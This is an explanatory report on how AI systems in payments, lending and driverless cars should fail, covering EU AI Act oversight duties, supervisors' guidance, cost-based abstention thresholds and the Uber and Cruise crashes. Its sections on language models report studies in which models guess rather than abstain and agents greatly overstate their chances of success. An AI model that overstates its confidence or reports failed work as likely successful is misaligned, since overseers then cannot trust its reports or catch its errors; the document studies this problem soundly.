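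Visa reports that the model matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a program that approved every purchase would match them about 93% of the time. Suppose the model agrees with issuers on exactly 95 of every 100 purchases and approves the same share as they do. Its five mistakes would then be 2.5 wrong approvals and 2.5 wrong refusals on average. Issuers would have refused seven of the 100 purchases, so the model would approve more than a third of those.

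That may still be worthwhile. The European Central Bank put fraud at 0.028% of the value of transactions on cards issued in the euro payments area in 2021, or less than 3 cents per €100. Fraud could rise several times over during an outage and still be small compared with the purchases blocked by fixed limits. Customers who overspend are probably a greater risk to issuers, but issuers can reduce that risk by sharing more information beforehand. Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorization* describes a similar AI service, which uses over 200 variables and lets issuers supply a spending limit for each card.

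### When only the fraud check is late

If an issuer's whole system is slow, Mastercard's timer sends the purchase to stand-in processing or another backup the issuer has chosen. If only the fraud model is slow, the bank has to handle the delay itself, and the best design is to stop waiting for the model well before the network's time limit. Suppose the network allows the bank two seconds and the fraud model normally takes a twentieth of a second. A bank that stops waiting after a third of a second can still check the balance and apply simple fraud rules. If it waits the full two seconds, the network takes over and the purchase is decided without either the model or the bank's own balance check.

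EU law gives banks an option between approving and refusing a payment, which is to ask the customer for more proof of identity. Customers normally have to prove their identity in two ways for an online payment, for instance with a password and a phone. A bank may skip this for payments of up to €500 if its fraud rate is low enough and a real-time risk analysis finds nothing suspicious. If the analysis didn't run, the bank can't use that exemption and must generally ask for the second proof. Whether the payment goes through then depends on that proof, which the real customer can usually supply in a few seconds and a thief usually can't.

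For instant payments, the EU instead removed a sanctions check from the moment of payment. Euro-area banks must complete these transfers within ten seconds, which leaves no time for staff to investigate a customer whose name resembles one on an EU sanctions list, so banks used to reject many legitimate transfers. They must now check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day, and may not repeat that check during an instant transfer. Far fewer legitimate transfers are refused as a result, though a person newly added to the list could still use instant payments for a few hours.

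### What refusing costs

Freezing an account can do much more damage than declining a purchase. During the pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for several US states and faced a wave of fraud. In 2020 it began freezing accounts based on an automated fraud filter, without a proper investigation. Many of the people it cut off were entitled to the money and had little other income. In 2022 two US regulators fined the bank $225 million and ordered it to compensate customers.

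The bank's filter failed closed whenever it detected a warning sign. This would have done much less harm if customers could have quickly reached someone able to unfreeze their accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default works only if someone responds to complaints from people who are denied access.

In lending, even the applicant may not recognise a wrong refusal. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those borrowers default, which the lender can count as mistakes. If 200 of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender never finds out, because it didn't lend to them. Ordinary monitoring therefore reveals wrong approvals much more readily than wrong refusals, which probably makes lenders' models too cautious over time.

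EU law gives some refused borrowers a way to challenge the decision. The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions that rely solely on automated processing. When it allows them, the person can in most cases ask for human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. From 20 November 2026, a new consumer credit directive lets borrowers ask a lender to have a person review an automated assessment and the resulting decision.

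US law gives applicants no general right to human review. Lenders must usually tell consumers of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must give specific reasons for a refusal if asked. A lender whose model is down can therefore hold applications for a limited time.

### Which financial uses are high-risk

The AI Act classes two financial uses as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list does not include loans to companies or ordinary algorithmic trading.

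The Act expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud from the credit-scoring category. A European bank could therefore run an AI fraud filter like Bank of America's without meeting the high-risk requirements, although such a filter can cut people off from their money more abruptly than a refused loan. Data protection law would still apply. The exclusion doesn't cover Visa's stand-in model, which isn't a fraud detector, but the model probably doesn't count as assessing creditworthiness because it decides on purchases from existing accounts.

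### What Articles 14 and 15 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider") to design it so that human overseers can decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseers must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a small lender's tool may need less extensive controls than a national credit agency's.

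Article 14 does not require the system to stop by itself when something breaks, so the stop button, like a trading firm's kill function, works only if somebody uses it. The provider must also make it possible for the people overseeing the system to understand its limits and stay aware that they may trust it too readily.

The Act doesn't define "safe state", and it's unclear what the term means in lending. Suppose a lender receives 5,000 applications a day and stops its scoring model. If the software refuses every application, the lender avoids bad loans, but applicants can't borrow from it. If the software sends every application to ten staff who can each review 30 a day, the backlog grows by 4,700 a day. An older, simpler scoring model that staff have already checked and keep ready would usually be a better fallback.

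The Act's one hard block applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No equivalent rule applies to credit or insurance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so they can comply without a fail-safe plan if they make the system resilient in another way. The Act's introduction describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely, which is narrower than the aviation meaning of "fail-safe".

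Article 26 of the EU AI Act has the clearest duty to stop, which falls on the "deployer", the organisation using the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

| Article | Mandatory | Optional or left open |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | People can override the output and halt the system | The kind of stop procedure, and what happens to pending cases |
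| 15 | As much resilience to errors and faults as possible | Redundancy, backup plans and fail-safe plans |
| 26 | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer suspends it if it presents a risk | How to serve customers during the suspension |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, fills part of the last gap for banks and insurers. It requires financial firms to have continuity plans for their computer systems and to test them. It covers AI because it covers all their software, but it protects the firm's important functions rather than individual applicants.

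### Self-assessment and missing standards

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. As passed in 2024, the Act lets providers of credit and insurance systems do this without an outside examination. They check their own quality management and technical documentation, then sign a declaration of conformity. A bank that builds its own scoring model counts as the provider. European rules require a similar self-assessment of trading firms, whereas an airliner needs outside approval.

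National authorities can inspect systems afterwards. For financial firms, the authority is normally their existing financial supervisor. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers also lack an agreed measure of what is good enough. Europe's standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for the Act. These will be voluntary, but a provider that follows one will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without them, a lender has to work out for itself what "as resilient as possible" requires. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, cites late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment as reasons for the changes.

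One of those changes delays the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, the trade body for European leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring and insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Systems already in use may remain exempt for longer, since the 2024 text covers those introduced before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore have a reason to avoid making needed improvements to an old model.

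IEEE 7009, a standard published by the engineering body IEEE in 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It sets out methods for designing and testing fail-safe mechanisms and for rating how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The rating is useful because a "fail-safe" can be anything from a tested backup model to an untested off switch. The standard is voluntary and isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity, but a lender could still use it to support its case under Article 15.

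### What supervisors ask for

Most financial supervisors have written general advice on managing models or AI, and left fallback to their rules on business continuity.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance banks had relied on since 2011, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

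The guidance doesn't specify a fallback for a failed model, human review of individual decisions or a means of shutdown. The closest it comes is suggesting limits on use or closer monitoring for models that a bank needs urgently and hasn't finished validating. It also advises banks to consider what could affect several models at once, such as shared data or assumptions. That would be worth asking about stand-in models, since hundreds of issuers use Visa's.

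The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models, including those for credit scoring, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The consultancy KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on both. Until then, banks have to extend their own controls to these systems, whose behaviour is the hardest to predict.

FINRA told US brokers in 2024 that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Those binding rules require firms to supervise their business and to have a continuity plan that lets them meet their obligations to customers. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests but does not require that firms consider where AI agents need a "human in the loop" and how to restrict what agents can do.

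The Bank of England's approach also combines binding rules with softer expectations. The PRA, part of the Bank, requires banks and insurers to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and, since March 2025, to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. If a bank's payment service relies on an AI fraud check, the bank needs a way to keep payments moving without it. A separate PRA statement on model risk has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Under it, the PRA expects these banks to restrict or adjust models that perform badly. The statement covers AI models but doesn't require a stop button.

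The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published the most specific of the four AI texts on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. If an institution can't reduce the risk of an outside supplier's AI to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. Before adopting such a tool, it should assess the contingency plans for unexpected behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

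MAS also wants closer attention to AI that could unfairly deny people credit or insurance, so its guidelines treat wrong refusals as a risk to manage. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, such as testing and human oversight, start a year later. Failing to follow MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but it can count against an institution when MAS assesses its risk.

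| Supervisor | Fallback | Human review | Shutdown | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies | None specified | Experts challenge the model, not each decision | None specified | No |
| FINRA | Continuity plan | Supervision of the business, with human checks on agents suggested | Limits on agents suggested | General rules yes, AI suggestions no |
| Bank of England | Keep important services within a disruption limit | Independent review of models | Restrict models that perform badly | Resilience rules yes, model statement no |
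| MAS | Contingency plans for suppliers' AI | Human oversight, in proportion to risk | Consider suspending suppliers' AI that is too risky | No |

The binding entries in the table mostly concern keeping services running, whereas the trading rules require firms to block orders. This difference in emphasis makes sense because a bank's customers depend on its services in a way that a market doesn't depend on any one firm's orders.

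### Customers' own AI agents

All these texts concern AI that a financial firm has chosen to use. Customers are also starting to give AI agents access to their accounts, and a bank may then have no way to tell the agent from the customer. In November 2026, MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned people not to share login details with agents because the safeguards were still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). An agent that logs in with the customer's password passes the bank's identity check even if it then does something the customer never asked for.

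The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans a common "know your agent" protocol, which would let a bank check an AI agent's identity and authority. A bank could then refuse an agent's payment above an agreed amount while still accepting the same payment from the customer. MAS has also worked with the industry on a framework for agents that financial firms run. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person must step in and what the firm records.

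## When a model should act, ask or stop

A firm that runs an AI agent has to decide when a person must step in. Having staff check every decision would be slow and expensive, but without any checks every mistake would get through. A common compromise is to let the agent act alone when its risk of error is below a set threshold and have it ask a person otherwise.

### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of asking

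The standard way to set the threshold comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and "rejections", in which the machine does not name the character, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose an agent approves payments to suppliers. A wrong payment costs the firm $10,000 on average, and a review costs $5 (invented figures). If *p* is the probability that a payment is wrong, approving it without review costs *p* × $10,000 on average. The agent should therefore approve a payment without asking for a review only if *p* × $10,000 is less than $5, which means *p* is below 0.05%.

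*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule, with the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of rejection written as *c*. The system abstains if the probability of its best answer is 1 − *c* or less. Here *c* is 5/10,000, so the agent must be more than 99.95% sure to act alone. The threshold is this high only because a review costs so little compared with a mistake. If a wrong payment cost $50, the agent could act alone at any risk of error below 10%.

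The agent can also refuse a payment. Suppose refusing a correct payment costs $200 in late fees and lost supplier goodwill. Refusing then costs (1 − *p*) × $200 on average, which is less than the $5 review only if *p* is above 97.5%. The agent should therefore act when *p* is below 0.05%, refuse when it is above 97.5%, and ask when it is in between.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. Likewise, the agent only needs to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on. If it estimates a risk of 0.01% and the true figure is 0.04%, it still makes the right choice as long as no threshold lies between them.

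### When the estimate or the reviewer is wrong

Larger errors in the estimate are expensive. Suppose the model estimates a 0.01% risk for a group of payments and the true risk is 1%. By the model's estimate, approving one costs $1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask for a review. The true average cost is $100, 20 times the cost of a review. Over 1,000 such payments, the firm can expect ten errors costing $100,000 in total. Reviewing all the payments would have cost $5,000.

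Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The firm might, for example, set a stricter threshold for new suppliers if the model has been overconfident about them.

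Reviewers also make mistakes, which raises the threshold. If they miss one wrong payment in five, a review prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold rises to 5/8,000, or 0.0625%. If they also block 1% of correct payments at $200 each, a review costs about $2 more and the threshold rises to about 0.09%. These changes are small compared with the model's hundredfold error, and reviewing the 1,000 risky payments would still be worthwhile. Reviewers would catch eight of the ten errors, and the total cost would be about $27,000, including the two missed errors, the reviews and the wrongly blocked payments.

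*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that it causes harm, times the severity of the harm. For the reviewed payments, that is 1% × 20% × $10,000, or $20 each. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations tend to spend too much on improving the model, which reduces the first factor, and too little on improving oversight, which reduces the second. Their argument is theoretical, and they haven't measured this imbalance.

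There is good reason to doubt that reviewers would keep catching 80% of errors. Among payments just above the 0.05% threshold, a reviewer would see about 2,000 correct ones for every wrong one, and may well start approving everything, much as Citigroup's traders learned to dismiss pop-up warnings.

### Coverage and error

A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides by itself. Higher coverage saves reviewers' time but usually means more errors, because the system has to decide harder cases. An error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, since a model that abstained from every case would make no errors but would also be useless.

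Suppose the firm handles 10,000 payments a day. Of these, 7,000 have a 0.01% risk of being wrong, 2,700 a 0.04% risk, 250 a 2% risk and 50 a 20% risk. The table shows what happens if the firm reviews the riskiest groups first and its reviewers catch every error.

| Payments reviewed | Coverage | Expected errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.8 | $167,800 | $0 | $167,800 |
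| 50 | 99.5% | 6.8 | $67,800 | $250 | $68,050 |
| 300 | 97% | 1.8 | $17,800 | $1,500 | $19,300 |
| 3,000 | 70% | 0.7 | $7,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The cheapest option is to review only the 300 payments above the 0.05% threshold. Reviewing another 2,700 would cost $13,500 and prevent about one more error a day, worth $10,800.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the best possible system rejects cases at each threshold. In principle, the firm could use this to estimate its error rate without checking any answers. But the estimate also relies on accurate probabilities, so an overconfident model would make it too low.

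### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold without trusting the model's confidence. It uses a set of past cases with known answers to find out how low the model's score for the right answer tends to go. For a model that chooses between several options, with a target of 85%, it works like this:

1. Collect calibration cases, say 400, and label each with the right option.
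2. Record the score the model gave to the right option in each case.
3. Rank those scores from highest to lowest and take the 341st. Suppose it is 0.2.
4. In a new case, keep every option that scores at least 0.2.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

The method is guaranteed to keep the right option at least 85% of the time if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among all 401, so its chance of falling in the top 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%.

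The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor. If the model often gives the right option a low score, the cut-off will be low, so more options will pass it and the model will ask for help more often.

However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 5% of cases are unusual, a system could keep the right option in 89% of ordinary cases and only 10% of unusual ones, and still meet the 85% target. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If a supplier's industry changes or criminals invent a new kind of fraud, last year's 400 cases no longer support it.

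Very low failure rates need much more data. To promise a failure rate of 0.05% by this method, the firm would need at least 1,999 calibration cases. With exactly 1,999, the lowest score among them would set the cut-off. With fewer, the method would have to keep every option, so the system would always ask.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this idea with language models. It used Google's PaLM 2 to plan tasks for robots. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model proposed four possible actions, and the system added "an option not listed here" and used conformal prediction to choose which options to keep. If more than one remained, the robot asked a person to choose.

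In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. The researchers therefore changed the method to treat each whole sequence as one case and gave it the lowest score from any of its steps.

In simulations with an 85% target, the system came closer to the target overall than the alternatives. A real robot arm sorting toy food with a 75% target completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps, while a simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72%. Across the experiments, Ren and colleagues report that the system needed 10 to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The robot still needed help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials.

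In an office kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the person always gives a correct answer.

### Why language models guess

Ren's robots asked because the researchers had built a system around the model that made them ask. A language model can also abstain without such a system. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. In one example, an owner gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

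Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them worse, cutting abstention by 24% on average in the two models the researchers compared with their original versions. Letting one of these models reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain.

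These results are now quite old for this field, since the models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small language model classified whether each answer counted as abstaining, and its labels matched human ones only 88% of the time. Still, the results suggest that a firm can't assume a more capable model will ask more sensibly. A prompt describing when to abstain helped, and it didn't make the models much more likely to abstain when they should have answered.

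One likely cause is the way developers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore tend to favour models that guess.

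Kalai and colleagues propose instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is nine points. For a model that is 90% sure, the expected gain from answering (0.9 points) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9), so answering and abstaining are equally good. This scoring applies Chow's rule to exams. For the payments agent, *t* would be 0.9995 and the penalty 1,999 points, far larger than any they suggest.

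A follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, telling them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, worse than a model that never answered. With the three-point penalty, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong.

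The researchers also tried asking each model twice and having it abstain if its answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, it improved every model's score.

### How well agents predict their own failures

An agent on a long task needs to estimate whether the whole task will succeed, which is harder than judging one answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 software repair tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished repairs and estimate the chance that each one worked.

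| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely separated good repairs from bad ones. When a working repair was compared with a failed one, the models' estimates favored the working one only 51 to 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. On tasks that failed, 72% of the reviews gave a success probability of at least 70%, so a firm that automatically accepted repairs at that threshold would have accepted most of the failures.

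Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced that figure to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad repairs. A simple statistical correction brought its estimates much closer to the actual success rate, but didn't help identify which repairs would fail. If most estimates end up near 35%, a threshold will accept almost all repairs or almost none.

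Asking a second model may not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. This resembles a common-cause failure in a reactor's sensor channels.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate with all three methods it tested. It was more positive about using confidence to rank cases by risk, but warned against treating the numbers as probabilities without correcting them first. A ranking is enough to choose which 300 payments to review, but applying a 0.05% threshold requires accurate probabilities.

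Checking each step separately doesn't establish whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of every step in a 50-step task, and is right about 99% of steps. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 61% of the time. It succeeds 99% of the time if the errors all occur in the same few tasks, but only 50% of the time if no task ever has more than one error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and reports that errors were related in real runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared late in long runs.

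Better training may make a model's confidence more accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for right answers tends to make its confidence less accurate, and that adding a penalty based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome improves it. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence then receives a penalty of 0.81, while one given with 60% confidence receives 0.36. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, scoring the confidence at each step against the final outcome of the task, and reports that this turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of success or failure. Such a signal can be good enough to stop many failing tasks early and still be far too inaccurate for a threshold of one in 2,000.

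### How many questions people can answer

Chow's rule treats the cost of asking as fixed. In practice, it rises sharply once reviewers have more cases than they can handle.

If the payments firm escalates 3% of its 10,000 daily decisions and each review takes four minutes, the 300 reviews take 20 hours, which three people can do in a seven-hour day. If an unusual event, such as a new tax rule that changes most invoices, lowers the model's confidence and raises the escalation rate to 40%, the 4,000 reviews would take about 267 hours and need about 38 people that day.

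The three reviewers would get through 315 cases and leave 3,685 unanswered. Even if everything returned to normal the next day, they would have only one spare hour a day for the backlog, so clearing it would take about 246 working days. Halving the time per review would still leave most cases unanswered, and would probably make the reviewers miss more errors.

Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers a firm needs. Requests for help tend to arrive together because one event can make many decisions uncertain at once. For example, a power cut in San Francisco led to a surge of requests from Waymo's driverless cars. Hiring 38 reviewers for a rare bad day would be expensive, so most firms will sometimes have more requests than they can answer.

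### When nobody answers

A threshold for when an agent should ask for approval also needs a rule for how long the agent waits for an answer and what it does if none comes. An agent fails open if it treats silence as approval and fails closed if it treats silence as refusal.

The costs in the payments example also determine what to do when no reviewer is available. Acting costs *p* × $10,000 on average and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × $200, so acting is cheaper if *p* is below about 2%. A payment with a 1% risk should therefore go to a reviewer if one is free, and go through if nobody is. With no reviewer, a payment with a 5% risk should be refused. If a payment can wait until tomorrow at little cost, holding it is better than acting or refusing, although an agent partway through a task may not be able to pause without leaving the work half done.

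An event that triggers thousands of requests also makes the model's estimates less reliable, because the new cases don't resemble those used to calibrate it. During a surge, the firm should rely less on *p* and more on facts it can check directly, such as the size of the payment and whether it can be reversed. It might let small payments to established suppliers through, hold the rest, and have its three reviewers start with the largest. The firm needs to choose these defaults beforehand, because they would determine what happens to 92% of the escalated payments on the day of the surge.

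## Driverless cars that stopped, moved off or waited for help

A payment can often wait until the next day, but a driverless car that stops to wait for an answer may block an ambulance. Moving the car out of the way or letting it keep driving can do even more harm. In 2018, an Uber test car that kept going killed a pedestrian, and in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the road as it pulled over. In December 2025, hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stopped during a power cut, many of them waiting for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

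### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stopped state an automated vehicle is designed to reach when it can't continue. It is meant to reduce the risk of a crash but isn't necessarily safe. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk doesn't have to be "minimal" in any objective sense, and that the SAE document defining the term includes a disclaimer that the document is not about safety.

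Stopping in the lane requires the least from a damaged car, which needs only its brakes and a rough estimate of where the lane goes. The main danger comes from other traffic. A driver who sees the stopped car from 300 feet away has about eight seconds to react at 25 mph, but only about three at 65 mph. The car also blocks the road until it moves or someone removes it.

Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car has to find a clear space and detect what is beside, behind and underneath it. The fault that interrupted the trip may have damaged those abilities. Driving on to a motorway exit or a depot requires even more working equipment. Driving on may be sensible if one of a dozen cameras has failed, but not if the steering is unreliable.

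Companies also use remote assistance, in which staff look through the car's cameras and respond to its requests for help or suggest a route. The car usually still drives itself, so assistance can work over a connection too slow for remote steering. If nobody responds, the car follows the default its designers chose.

### Uber in Tempe: the car kept going

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman at 39 mph in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified her.

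| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two above |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
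| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such people.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Uber intended the pause to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for a way around it, or to let the human operator take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

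After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

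Uber's design failed open because the car kept driving while the software checked the hazard. The software had not detected a fault, and it reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. But when an object's label switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times, that is good evidence that the software cannot identify it, and Uber's software just started its assessment over with each new label.

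### What earlier braking would have done

By a rough calculation, removing the one-second pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. The car was about 73 feet from the woman when the pause began, according to the NTSB's figures, and Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, which is much more survivable.

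Slowing down in response to the changing labels would have helped more. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 160 feet away and could have stopped in roughly 140 feet, even under the original limits. If the car had slowed when the labels first changed, it would not have needed to brake hard.

Uber had suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those collisions followed unnecessary braking.

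The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The backup was clearly worth having, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the system might have avoided her less often in reality.

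The operator was the remaining backup, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. As with the airline crews, the design's safety depended on people performing in a way the company hadn't shown they would.

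Uber removed the pause, let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision, and kept Volvo's system on. The software now kept an object's movement history when the object's label changed. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms. That result is only partly reassuring, because Uber had restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, where a car has much more time to check what it sees.

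### Cruise in San Francisco: the car pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath it 1.78 seconds after the impact.

The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had recorded a side collision and was designed to pull the car out of traffic after one. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

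According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found three errors behind the manoeuvre. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the ordinary sense. The cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify what they were.

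The car stopped because one of its wheels was spinning too fast for the car's movement. That triggered a degraded mode, which slowed the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The wheel check used no information about pedestrians, but it caught a mistake that the far more sophisticated vision system had missed.

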